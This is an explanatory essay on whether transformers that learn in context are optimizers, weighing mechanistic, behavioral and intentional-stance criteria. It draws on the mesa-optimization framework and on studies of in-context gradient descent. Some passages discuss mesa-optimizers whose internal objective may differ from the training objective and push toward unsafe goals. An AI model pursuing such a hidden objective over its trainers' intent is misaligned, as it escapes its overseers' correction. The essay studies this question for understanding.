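# Do In-Context Learners Optimize? What Behavioral, Intentional-Stance and Mechanistic Criteria Say

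## What is an in-context learner, and what would make it an optimizer?

A trained neural network learns in context when it improves at a task from examples or feedback in its input while its weights stay the same. Large language models made this phenomenon familiar. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that receives a few French words with their English translations, then a French word on its own, and outputs the translation. It would not have done this without the examples, which raises the question of whether the network is running a learning procedure of its own, and whether that makes it an optimizer. The answer depends on the definition of "optimizer", since some definitions are based on the algorithm a system runs internally and others on what the system does or brings about.

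### Tokens, layers and fixed weights

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model and may be plain numbers in a laboratory experiment. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at others, converts the match scores into proportions, and adds an average of information from those positions, weighted by these proportions. A small feed-forward network then updates each vector separately. Each layer adds to a running state, so later layers can build on what earlier ones computed. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, "depth can behave like computation time".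 One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

The weights are the numbers that determine how the layers compare, average and rewrite vectors. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights over a very large number of sequences, each time in the direction that lowers the prediction error. After training, the weights are fixed, and only the activations, the intermediate vectors, differ between inputs. Anything the network learns from the examples in its context must therefore be stored in the activations, and is lost when the context is removed.

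Every network that takes an input gives different outputs for different inputs, so mere sensitivity to the prompt is too weak a criterion. Garg and colleagues offer a stricter one. Take a class of functions and draw one, f, at random. Show the model M a prompt P made of k examples (x₁, f(x₁)), …, (xₖ, f(xₖ)) and a fresh query input. M learns the class in context, up to an error ε, if

E[ℓ(M(P), f(x_query))] ≤ ε,

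where ℓ measures the error of a single answer and E averages over prompts. This is a property of the model alone, however it came about. The definition also leaves the algorithm entirely open, and that is why the question of optimization can arise at all.

To see whether transformers meet it, Garg and colleagues trained one from scratch, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, on prompts drawn from random linear rules in 20 dimensions. On new rules, its squared error in a single forward pass, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. This is close to least squares, the best possible method here, which reaches zero error at 20 examples.

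### One example, four learners

In a small version of the same task, the context holds one pair, x = 1 and y = 2. The hidden rule is y = wx, and the network must answer a query without being given w. The correct w is 2, so the right answer is 2 at the query x = 1 and 6 at x = 3. Four idealized learners handle this task differently.

The gradient descender holds a running value for w and improves it layer by layer. The squared-error loss on the single example is L(w) = ½(2 − w)², and a gradient step of size η changes w to w + η(2 − w). Starting from w = 0 with η = ½, the first four layers give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. After ten layers w is 1.998, which is effectively 2. No single number inside the network need correspond to w, which may be implied only by the predictions. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, construct weights with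 which one simplified attention layer performs one such step.

The closed-form solver computes the best w at once, without a sequence of improving guesses. For this family of rules, the least-squares formula is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², which here is 2/1. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Akyürek and colleagues found that the outputs of transformers trained on linear regression align closely with those of both ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and gradient descent. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) designed an explicit closed-form layer that solves a regularized least-squares problem in a single step, while their stack of ordinary linear attention layers would need infinitely many.

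The copier returns the label of the example whose x is nearest to the query. With one example in the context, it returns 2 whatever the query is. A similar mechanism in language models is the induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In Garg and colleagues' linear experiments, averaging the labels of the nearest examples did far worse than the trained transformer.

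The lookup table stores an answer for every combination of context and query seen in training, and computes nothing else. If training included the context (1, 2) with the query 1 but never with the query 3, the table returns 2 for the query 1 and has no entry for the query 3.

| Learner | Procedure | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descender | Improves an implied w step by step | 2 | 6 |
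| Closed-form solver | Computes the best w in one go | 2 | 6 |
| Copier | Repeats the nearest example's label | 2 | 2 |
| Lookup table | Retrieves a stored answer | 2 | No entry |

On its training prompts, a lookup table's output depends on the examples exactly as a learner's would, even though one might object that the table is not a learner. Given the context (1, 5) and the query 1, for example, it returns 5 if that combination is stored. If prompts only came from a finite list, the table would pass the average-error criterion with a perfect score, but it has no answer for prompts outside the list.

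Real transformers do not seem to work this way on regression tasks. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the inputs alone lie in an 800-dimensional space, so a test prompt is, as Garg and colleagues put it, astronomically unlikely to be close to a training prompt. They also considered a weaker form of memorization, in which the network stores the rules it has seen and picks the best match. Their model was trained on 32 million random rules. The best of these would give an error of about 0.2, but the model's error was below 0.001. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct rules did about as well, although the best stored rule would have given an error of about 0.5.

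In other settings the weaker form does occur. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network learned to identify which chain had produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's stored probabilities. With many, it formed an induction head that pools what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This is a form of copying, but it generalized to chains the network had never seen, so copying should not be assumed to be an inferior method. With an intermediate number of chains, the network generalized at first, then switched to memorizing with further training. The same architecture and training objective can therefore produce different algorithms, depending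 on how varied the data are and how long training lasts.

It is unsettled how far any of this carries over to large language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes two rival theories, that in-context learning is a collection of pre-learned pattern-matching heuristics and that it is learned optimization. It finds ample evidence that transformers can perform learned optimization on simple supervised tasks, but little evidence on whether training on language produces it. It also reports disagreement about which algorithm the network runs, even for linear regression.

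In the running example, which answer is "right" depends on the rule assumed. The pair (1, 2) fits y = 2x, y = x + 1, and the rule that y is always 2, under which the copier's answer at x = 3 would be correct. A finite context never determines a single rule by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes the choice among rules to an implicit prior that the network acquired in training. The gradient descender and the closed-form solver give 6 because the assumption y = wx is built into them.

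### The definition of 2019, and the bottle cap

The best-known mechanistic test comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for candidates that do well by an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The candidates may be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or something similar.

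Producing good results does not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs until one held water. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but that the classifiers do not in general optimize anything themselves. All four learners above, including the lookup table, could be products of optimization in this sense, whether or not any of them is an optimizer.

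Hubinger and colleagues coined the word mesa-optimizer for a network, produced by training, that itself runs an optimization process. The term refers to the whole network, not an agent inside it. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below", and they pair it with "meta", above. The base optimizer is the training algorithm that finds the network, and its base objective is the criterion by which it selects among networks. The mesa-objective is the objective the mesa-optimizer uses in its internal search. No programmer wrote down this objective, and it may differ from the base objective.

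The behavioral objective, by contrast, is the objective a system appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone. More formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from that behavior. Every system has one, arguably even a brick, because we can always define a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Such an objective describes the system accurately but doesn't help us predict what it will do.

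The running example shows the difference between a behavioral objective and a mesa-objective. At x = 1, "make the squared error small" describes all four learners. At x = 3 it no longer fits the copier, and the objective that does fit ("repeat the nearest label") just restates the copier's rule. The gradient descender and the closed-form solver would give the same answer to any query, apart from rounding, so they must share a behavioral objective. Whether they share a mesa-objective, or have one at all, depends on their internal computation. The gradient descender moves through a series of values for w, while the closed-form solver evaluates a formula without comparing candidates.

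Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and their mechanistic test rests on the expectation that internal search produces this coherence. In a footnote, they call this a reasonable assumption but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. Someone who doubts the assumption has reason to examine directly whether a system pushes towards a coherent objective.

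Three accounts offer ways to judge whether a system is an optimizer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and is useful if it predicts what the system will do. Another account, drawn from dynamical systems theory, counts something as an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad set of states to a small target set and continues to do so despite perturbations. Eliezer Yudkowsky's optimization power, set out in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures in bits how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would be without an optimizer.

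### What counts as the system

All of these accounts speak of "a system", and with in-context learners the phrase can refer to at least three things.

The narrowest boundary encloses one forward pass. The weights and input are fixed, and only the activations change from layer to layer. For the gradient descender, they take the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and network depth serves as time. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues work within this boundary when they match K attention layers to K steps of gradient descent.

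A wider boundary includes the learner as its context grows. Here time runs along the sequence, and the prediction changes as each new example arrives. In their later paper, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues describe a series of implied parameters, one for each point in the sequence, that the transformer revises as more tokens appear. *When Context Sticks* (2026) likewise treats the transformer as an inner-loop optimizer that updates its hypothesis with every token. The two time axes are easy to confuse because a transformer can compute its predictions for every prefix of a sequence in one forward pass.

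Whether we measure improvement along the sequence or within a forward pass can change whether a learner appears to improve. As the context grows from (1, 2) to include (2, 4) and then (3, 6), with the query fixed at x = 3, the copier's output goes from 2 to 4 to 6. Its error therefore falls from 4 to 2 to 0, although it improves nothing within each forward pass. The closed-form solver has w = 2 from the first pair onwards, so it shows no improvement along the sequence. The gradient descender's w also stays at about 2, provided its step size is small enough for the larger inputs.

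The widest boundary encloses the learner and an environment it acts on. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, describes such agents. Their parameters stay fixed, but their choice of action changes with the context, which records earlier observations, actions and rewards. Each action affects what enters the context next. If the learner's output sets a valve, for example, and the resulting flow enters the context as the next example, a poor output changes which examples the learner will see. In the regression task, by contrast, a network that outputs 5 where it should output 6 still receives the same next pair.

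## Does in-context gradient descent pass the mechanistic test?

The gradient descender of the first section is an idealized learner that improves an implied w with every layer. From 2022 onwards, several groups looked for such a learner inside real transformers, and some reported finding a mesa-optimizer. Whether they were right depends on what the layers compute and how strictly one reads the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective.

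### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues published the basic construction in December 2022. Each token holds the input and label of one example, as (x, y). The attention is called "linear" because it uses raw match scores, without the softmax function that turns them into proportions in ordinary attention. To update token j, the layer multiplies a value from each example token i by the match score between i and j, then adds up the results.

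The weights determine what the match and the value are. In the construction, the match is xᵢ·xⱼ, the inner product of the two inputs. The value is the error that an initial guess W₀ makes on example i, scaled by −η/N, where η is the step size and N the number of examples. The x slots stay as they are, and each y slot changes to

yⱼ − (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ).

Gradient descent on the squared error (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ‖², starting from W₀, changes W by

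ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

The layer subtracts ΔWxⱼ from each label yⱼ, which is exactly the amount the gradient step would have added to the prediction for xⱼ.

This amounts to learning because yⱼ − (W₀ + ΔW)xⱼ equals (yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ) − W₀xⱼ, so the improved rule makes the same errors on the old labels as the old rule makes on the new labels. The layer keeps the rule fixed and updates the data, whereas an ordinary training loop updates the weights. *Gradient descent in activation space*, a critical essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that this suits a transformer, which already works by revising the vector at each token.

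If W₀ is zero, the y slot of an example always holds its remaining error, y − Wx. The query has no label, so its slot starts at 0 and accumulates −Wx. Flipping the sign at the end gives the prediction. In the running example, with one pair (1, 2), a step size of 0.5, and attention that reads only from the example, the first layer subtracts 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 from the example's label. The second layer has the same weights, but the label is now 1, so it subtracts 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5.

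| Layers passed | Implied w | Example's y slot (remaining error) | Query slot at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The existence of such weights doesn't mean that training finds them, but it did for a single linear layer trained on regression problems. The trained layer made the same predictions as one gradient step, and its output responded to small changes in the query in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1. For deeper networks, the similarity to plain gradient descent stayed below 1, and von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues got a match only with a variant they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs x between steps. *Gradient descent in activation space* objects that GD++ has extra parameters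 that one can adjust until the curves agree, and that the similarity again falls short of 1 with softmax attention. Both objections to the 2022 results seem fair, although later work gave an independent reason for transforming the inputs.

### Learning to predict the next token

The 2022 networks were trained directly on sets of labeled pairs, so learning in context was the task itself. In 2023, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues asked whether next-token prediction, which is how language models are trained, leads to the same mechanism. Their sequences came from three families of simulated dynamical systems. In the simplest, each state was the previous state multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix W* (a rotation or reflection), plus noise. In the second, the network received only part of the state, and in the third, the state passed through a small neural network at each step. Every sequence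 had a new W*, so no network could reach the lowest loss by memorizing a single one.

A network that wants the next state must somehow estimate W* from the sequence so far. Writing s for the states and Φ for the implied estimate, the objective that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues proposed for this inner problem is

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖², summed over the transitions seen up to time t.

Their Proposition 1 adapts the earlier construction to this setting. If each token holds the current state, the previous state and an initial prediction, one linear attention layer takes one gradient step on Lₜ at every position in parallel. A standard sequence has only one state per token, so a network would first have to combine neighboring states in one token. Trained seven-layer softmax transformers did this in their first layer. A linear probe, a simple decoder fitted to a network's activations,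 recovered the previous state almost perfectly from that layer's output. On sequences with partly hidden states, the probe recovered several earlier states, as the theory predicts.

Using several layers is harder because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Under this restriction, a stack of Proposition 1 layers gives a biased method that should be slower than ordinary gradient descent. Proposition 2 therefore uses a different method to compute the least-squares solution, with a small penalty 1/λ on large Φ. In one dimension, the least-squares prediction is a sum over past transitions multiplied by s/a, where s is the current state and a = Σsₖ² + 1/λ. Linear attention layers cannot divide, so they build s/a as the series s + (1 − a)s + (1 − a)²s + …, adding one term per layer. If s = 1 and a = 0.5, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. A last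 layer then takes a single gradient step with the transformed input to get the least-squares prediction.

The totals match the values of w in the running example because the series is itself gradient descent on the function ½au² − su, whose minimum is at u = s/a. But the quantity that improves from layer to layer is the transformed input, and no estimate of Φ appears until the last step. This matters for the later question of what the network searches through.

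The trained networks matched the theory to different degrees. One-layer linear networks implemented Proposition 1 almost exactly, including a learned step size and a learned starting point. In six-layer linear networks, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost nothing, so training had clearly found something highly structured. But they conceded that the compressed formula was convoluted and hard to connect to Proposition 2, so they turned to probes. They used one set to read the next state off each layer and another to read off the transformed input. Both sets worked better at deeper layers and with longer contexts, in linear networks and in full softmax transformers. They interpret the trained networks as hybrids that reduce the prediction error and transform the inputs at the same time.

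Probes of this kind are weaker evidence than they look. In the discussion below *Gradient descent in activation space*, one participant notes that predictions become easier to read off later layers in almost any network, since each layer builds more useful features from those before it. A single probe would have to work at every layer to show that a network revises the same prediction, but Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each layer.

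The comparison of errors is more persuasive. As context length grew, the prediction error of three-layer and seven-layer softmax transformers fell in almost the same way as the error of three or seven steps of Proposition 2. The theoretical method's parameters had been tuned for its own best performance rather than to match the transformer, which partly answers the complaint about GD++. The match also held on partly hidden and nonlinear sequences once the method received the right features, such as the true nonlinear transformation. Still, the transformer and the method could have equal errors while running different algorithms.

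A rival explanation is that the networks predict by similarity, like a soft version of the copier. They would retrieve past states similar to the present one and average what followed. To test this, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. From the second layer onwards, this changed little as long as the states had enough dimensions. Sharp retrieval needs a strongly nonlinear softmax, so it could not have survived the replacement. They also showed that the error of similarity-based prediction grows with the number of dimensions, while the error of least squares hardly does.

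Their name for the closed-form layer from the first section is the mesa-layer. For the running example, its estimate is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1/λ) = 2 / (1 + 1/λ).

With λ = 100 this is 1.98. With λ = 0.01 it is about 0.0198, almost exactly the 0.02 that one gradient step from zero gives with a step size of 0.01. Increasing λ therefore moves the formula from a single gradient step toward a full solution, and ordinary linear attention corresponds to small λ. In practice, the mesa-layer updates a running inverse with each new token, a method called recursive least squares. A network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed all the others in the study, and ordinary transformers approached its error as they became deeper.

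### A proof, and the data it needs

These results leave open whether training must arrive at the gradient step or just happened to in these experiments. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2024) proves that it must under certain conditions. The network is one layer of linear attention, trained to predict sequences in which each state is W times the previous one. W is a diagonal matrix that changes the phase of each coordinate but not its size. Training uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps and starts from weights that already have a simple diagonal pattern.

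Whether training produces gradient descent depends on the first state of each sequence. If its coordinates are drawn independently from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments, such as a normal distribution, training converges to the 2023 construction. The trained layer then takes one gradient step, from W = 0, on the squared error over the context. Zheng and colleagues prove that if every sequence instead starts with a vector of ones, the trained network does not perform plain gradient descent on that error. Their simulations suggest that it performs a preconditioned version, which rescales the step by different amounts in different directions.

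Even where the proof applies, the predictions can be poor. For normally distributed starting states with variance σ², training settles on a step size that approaches 1/(5σ²) for long sequences. On a long context, the prediction for a coordinate that started at x is the true value multiplied by x²/(5σ²). This factor averages 1/5, however long the context is. An exact prediction would require a step size of 1/x² for each coordinate, but the layer has only one step size for all of them. If the starting states have a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size c, the learned step is 1/c² and the predictions become exact. Zheng and colleagues expect deeper or more complex networks to overcome the limitation. For the mechanistic test, this result means that a network can provably take a gradient step on a known objective and still be bad at the task.

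### The definition, clause by clause

In-context gradient descent meets the "internally" condition. The computation takes place inside the forward pass, and the weights that implement it were learned in training rather than written by hand.

The search space is less obvious. The natural candidate is the space of linear rules: all real numbers w in the running example and all matrices Φ in the sequence experiments. Hubinger and colleagues treat the parameters of a machine-learning model as a legitimate search space, so linear rules should qualify. But the network never stores a rule explicitly. After two layers it holds a remaining error of 0.5 and a query slot of −1.5. Anyone who knows the original label can work out that w is 1.5, but in many dimensions the query slot reveals only what the rule does to that query. One could reply that a search may store its candidates in any format. This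 works for the 2022 construction, where each layer's slots correspond to a definite rule, but less well for Proposition 2, where the layers refine a transformed input. There the network does search step by step, but for the solution of a linear system, and the rule appears in a single step at the end.

Someone who accepts Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer can't reject in-context gradient descent for not being a search without rejecting the base optimizer too. In everyday language, searching involves comparing options, which a gradient step doesn't do. It takes one candidate, computes a direction, and moves, without checking whether the new candidate is better. With a step size of 2.5, the layers of the running example would send w from 0 to 5 and then to −2.5, further from 2 each time. But gradient descent works the same way when engineers use it to train networks, and Hubinger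 and colleagues give learning algorithms as their first example of optimizers because these algorithms search through parameters and improve them with respect to an objective.

This defense requires more than one gradient step. A single step from a fixed starting point is just a formula, w = η Σxᵢyᵢ/N, which a calculator could evaluate without comparing candidates. *Gradient descent in activation space* makes a similar point about the one-layer result. For linear models, a gradient step is itself a linear operation, so it is not very surprising that a linear layer can express it. Accepting one step as sufficient would also risk classifying copying circuits as optimizers. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a LessWrong post summarizing the 2022 work, reports that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues interpret an induction head, which is a copying circuit, as a single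 step of gradient descent.

The mesa-layer fails the search clause for the same reason, although it gives better answers. Its definition contains the expression "the Φ that minimizes the penalized squared error", but that expression belongs to the mathematics that led to the design. The layer itself updates an inverse matrix and never holds a worse candidate that it then improves. Its estimate changes as the context grows only because the data change. Hubinger and colleagues insist that being an optimizer is a property of the algorithm a system runs, so this verdict follows from their definition even though a deep gradient descender and a mesa-layer can give nearly identical predictions. The result is uncomfortable because the deep gradient descender counts as an optimizer while the mesa-layer, which minimizes the objective perfectly, does not.

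The hardest part of the test is the requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented". The slots contain an error y − Wx for each example, with a sign and a size, and the update multiplies these errors by the inputs and adds up the products. The layers drive the errors towards zero, but no step computes the squared error (y − Wx)². The update rule still determines the objective up to a constant, because it follows the slope of the squared error. Whether that makes the objective explicit or only implied depends on what "explicitly" means, and the 2019 paper does not settle this for a case like this one.

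The blogger nostalgebraist, whom the same LessWrong post quotes, thinks the answer is clearly no. On this view, a system that can't adapt to a change of objective is an optimizer only in a vacuous sense, much as even a brick has a behavioral objective. The transformers implement "gradient descent on squared error" as a single fixed routine, not as a general gradient-descent routine with squared error plugged into it. In the running example, minimizing the absolute error |y − wx| instead would require each step to depend only on the sign of the remaining error and not on its size, and w would go 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2. A linear layer cannot compute a sign, so the objective is built into the layer's form and no setting of its weights will produce this update.

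This is the best case against calling the network an optimizer, and it is strongest for one layer. But taken strictly, it would also rule out some ordinary optimization programs. A programmer can fit a line with a loop that contains only w ← w + η(y − wx)x. The loop never computes a loss, and it can't switch to absolute error unless someone rewrites it, but most people would still say that it optimizes w. The charge of vacuity also overlooks that squared error on the context is a simple function that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues wrote down before they examined the trained networks, rather than one reverse-engineered from whatever the network does. It correctly predicted what they would find in the weights of one-layer networks.

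The gradient descent account also predicts a specific mistake. After training their transformers on dynamical sequences, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues gave them ordinary regression problems, with inputs and labels alternating as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The networks had learned to treat every neighboring pair as a transition, so they also fit y₁ → x₂, which is meaningless in a regression problem. For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) become the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4. Least squares over all three transitions gives w = 14/9 (about 1.56), but the correct rule is w = 2. The real networks improved with more examples but did worse than proper regression, and their error rose briefly before it fell. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues traced this to the spurious pairs, and a control that ran least squares on the same sequences showed the same rise. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the mesa-objective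 from the base objective to describe this kind of case, in which a network pursues its own objective when the task calls for a different one, although here the consequences are harmless.

The best argument that it passes rests on this kind of result together with the multi-step networks. Davidad, quoted in the same post as nostalgebraist, called the 2022 paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". That seems too strong for a paper whose clearest result concerns a single layer. It is more defensible to say that a deep stack of 2022-style layers passes the mechanistic test if an error signal counts as representing the objective, and fails if the system has to compute the objective's value or be able to swap that objective for another. One-layer networks and the mesa-layer fail on either reading, since neither searches. The evidence supports some layered method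 for least squares in the deep networks produced by next-token training, but it does not establish which candidates the layers improve.

### From toy transformers to language models

None of these networks was a language model. At about the same time, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, by Dai, Sun and colleagues, made a more ambitious claim about language models. It argued that a GPT model produces "meta-gradients" from the examples in its prompt and applies them through attention, so that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of the model's own weights, so this claim concerns gradients for the entire network, whereas both papers by von Oswald and colleagues concerned a small linear rule implied by the activations.

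Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined the evidence for this stronger claim in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). Dai and colleagues had measured how similarly a model's attention outputs shift when it is prompted with examples and when it is fine-tuned on them. Deutch and colleagues found that the original similarity measure was misleading because of how it normalized the vectors. Two unrelated random shifts of suitable length could score 0.25, while a real language model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 0.187 across six text classification datasets. Without the normalization, the model's average fell to 0.102.

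They also ran the comparison on models with random weights. Such models cannot learn in context, so any similarity they show can't be due to a learned optimizer. On a dataset of film-review sentences, the untrained model scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05, and the untrained models did at least as well on most datasets by this measure. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention patterns, the trained model did better on three of five datasets.

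Deutch and colleagues also gave a structural reason to doubt the claim. In a forward pass, the computation at each layer can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer depends on gradients from later layers. They designed a version of gradient descent that follows the forward order by updating each layer using the error of a prediction made at that layer. It resembled in-context learning more closely, with the average on the first measure rising from 0.102 to 0.167, but the scores remained low. This objection does not apply to the constructions of von Oswald and his co-authors, because the implied rule is shallow and no information has to travel backwards.

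Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) criticize both lines of work in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They argue that evidence that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent has been taken as evidence that the weights produced by training on natural text do implement it. The regression networks were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on, whereas language models are not. The 2022 construction also needs a step size that depends on the number of examples, with no explanation of how a model would obtain it.

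Shen and colleagues then examined the weights of LLaMA-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. The construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices to be zero, and the real matrices were far less sparse. This argument is weaker than the percentage makes it seem, because rotating the coordinates of the activations can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one without changing what the network computes. Their argument from order is better. Batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of its examples, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the same eight examples appeared in ten different orders. That rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not with a related method that gives more weight to some positions than to others. Direct comparisons also showed that fine-tuning and prompting changed the model's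 output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

The analogy with regression may also be the wrong one. *Gradient descent in activation space* observes that a language model shown a few countries and their capitals already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and uses the examples to identify which question is being asked. In a regression prompt, the task is clear and all the information about the rule is in the context. If much of in-context learning in language models is recognition of this sort, a least-squares solver would not explain it, and an internal search may have nothing to do beyond picking out a familiar task.

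The language models in these tests date from 2021 to 2023 and are small by present standards, so the negative results do not directly describe current systems. More recent work has mostly stayed with small transformers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) studies classification instead of regression, and softmax instead of linear attention. According to its subtitle, transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent", a form of gradient descent on functions built from similarities between examples. In the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the algorithm depended on the training data, so there may be no single answer to whether in-context learners use gradient descent.

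## When does the intentional stance credit an in-context learner with a goal?

A deep gradient descender can pass the mechanistic test while a closed-form solver that gives the same answers fails it. An account based only on behavior has to treat the two the same. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed such an account for beliefs and desires in general.

### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the system consists of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume the system will behave as designed. For example, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the design stance only covers designed behavior, so we can't use it to predict what the clock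 will do if someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

The third strategy is the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The main rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience so far. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward when the system falls short.

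Dennett holds that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". We can choose whether to use the strategy, but how well it would work is an objective fact about the system.

We can attribute beliefs and goals to anything, but doing so doesn't always help us predict what it will do. Dennett's example is a lectern that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we gain no predictive power because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the beliefs to fit. The same is true of the objective that anyone can assign to a brick. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of this within their own formal framework, where every system has an interpretation in terms of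 goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one.

A thermostat is a borderline case. We can predict its behavior by saying that it turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, but an engineer can predict it just as easily from its mechanism. Its beliefs also have very little content. If we connect the same device to a water tank, the state that was about temperature is now about the water level. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can recognize shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for fuel. With each addition, the device fits fewer environments, and its states are more definitely about heat and the particular room it heats. He sees no point in this series of additions where real belief begins.

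*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that the intentional description should unify behaviors that no single mechanistic explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many inputs, and no single chemical explanation applies to exactly those behaviors. A thermostat meets this condition poorly because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

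### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses information theory to measure how well a description predicts. Suppose we want to transmit a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending the color of each dot takes 900 bits. If the picture mostly alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, we can send that rule and a list of exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it. With enough noise, the list of exceptions grows until the rule no longer saves any bits.

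The same calculation applies to an in-context learner. Suppose recording 1,000 outputs takes 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total. If a description takes 500 bits to state and its errors take 2 bits per output to correct, the total falls to 2,500. With a simpler description that takes 100 bits to state and 4 bits per output to correct, the total is 4,100. Both descriptions pick out a real pattern, although the longer one saves more bits.

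The choice of stance also depends on how much computation a prediction takes. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, trillions of these cells could form a chess-playing computer. Applying the rule would predict the grid perfectly, but only after an enormous calculation. Someone who recognizes that the grid is playing chess can work out its likely next move in their head, at some risk of error. Dennett accepts that physical predictions are more accurate than design predictions, and design predictions more accurate than intentional ones. The less accurate stances can still be the better choice because they take much less computation.

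The intentional stance avoids the hardest dispute about the mechanistic test, which is whether an error signal counts as an "explicitly represented" objective. In Dennett's view, a rule of thought need not be explicitly represented, any more than the principles of aerodynamics are in the design of a bird's wing. Selection for good design can produce behavior that follows a rule without any explicit representation of the rule. Training is also a kind of selection, so a network could behave as though it pursued an objective without explicitly representing it.

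### What the learner would believe and want

To apply Dennett's recipe to an in-context learner, we need to know its purpose and its experience. Training adjusted the weights to reduce prediction error, so the natural desire to attribute is to predict accurately. Its experience consists of the training tasks and the examples now in the context, so the natural belief to attribute is a probability distribution over tasks. Before any examples arrive, this distribution, called the prior, matches how often each task occurred in training. Each example then updates it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each task's probability by how likely the example is under that task, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If accuracy means low squared error, the best prediction is the average of the tasks' answers, weighted by the tasks' probabilities.

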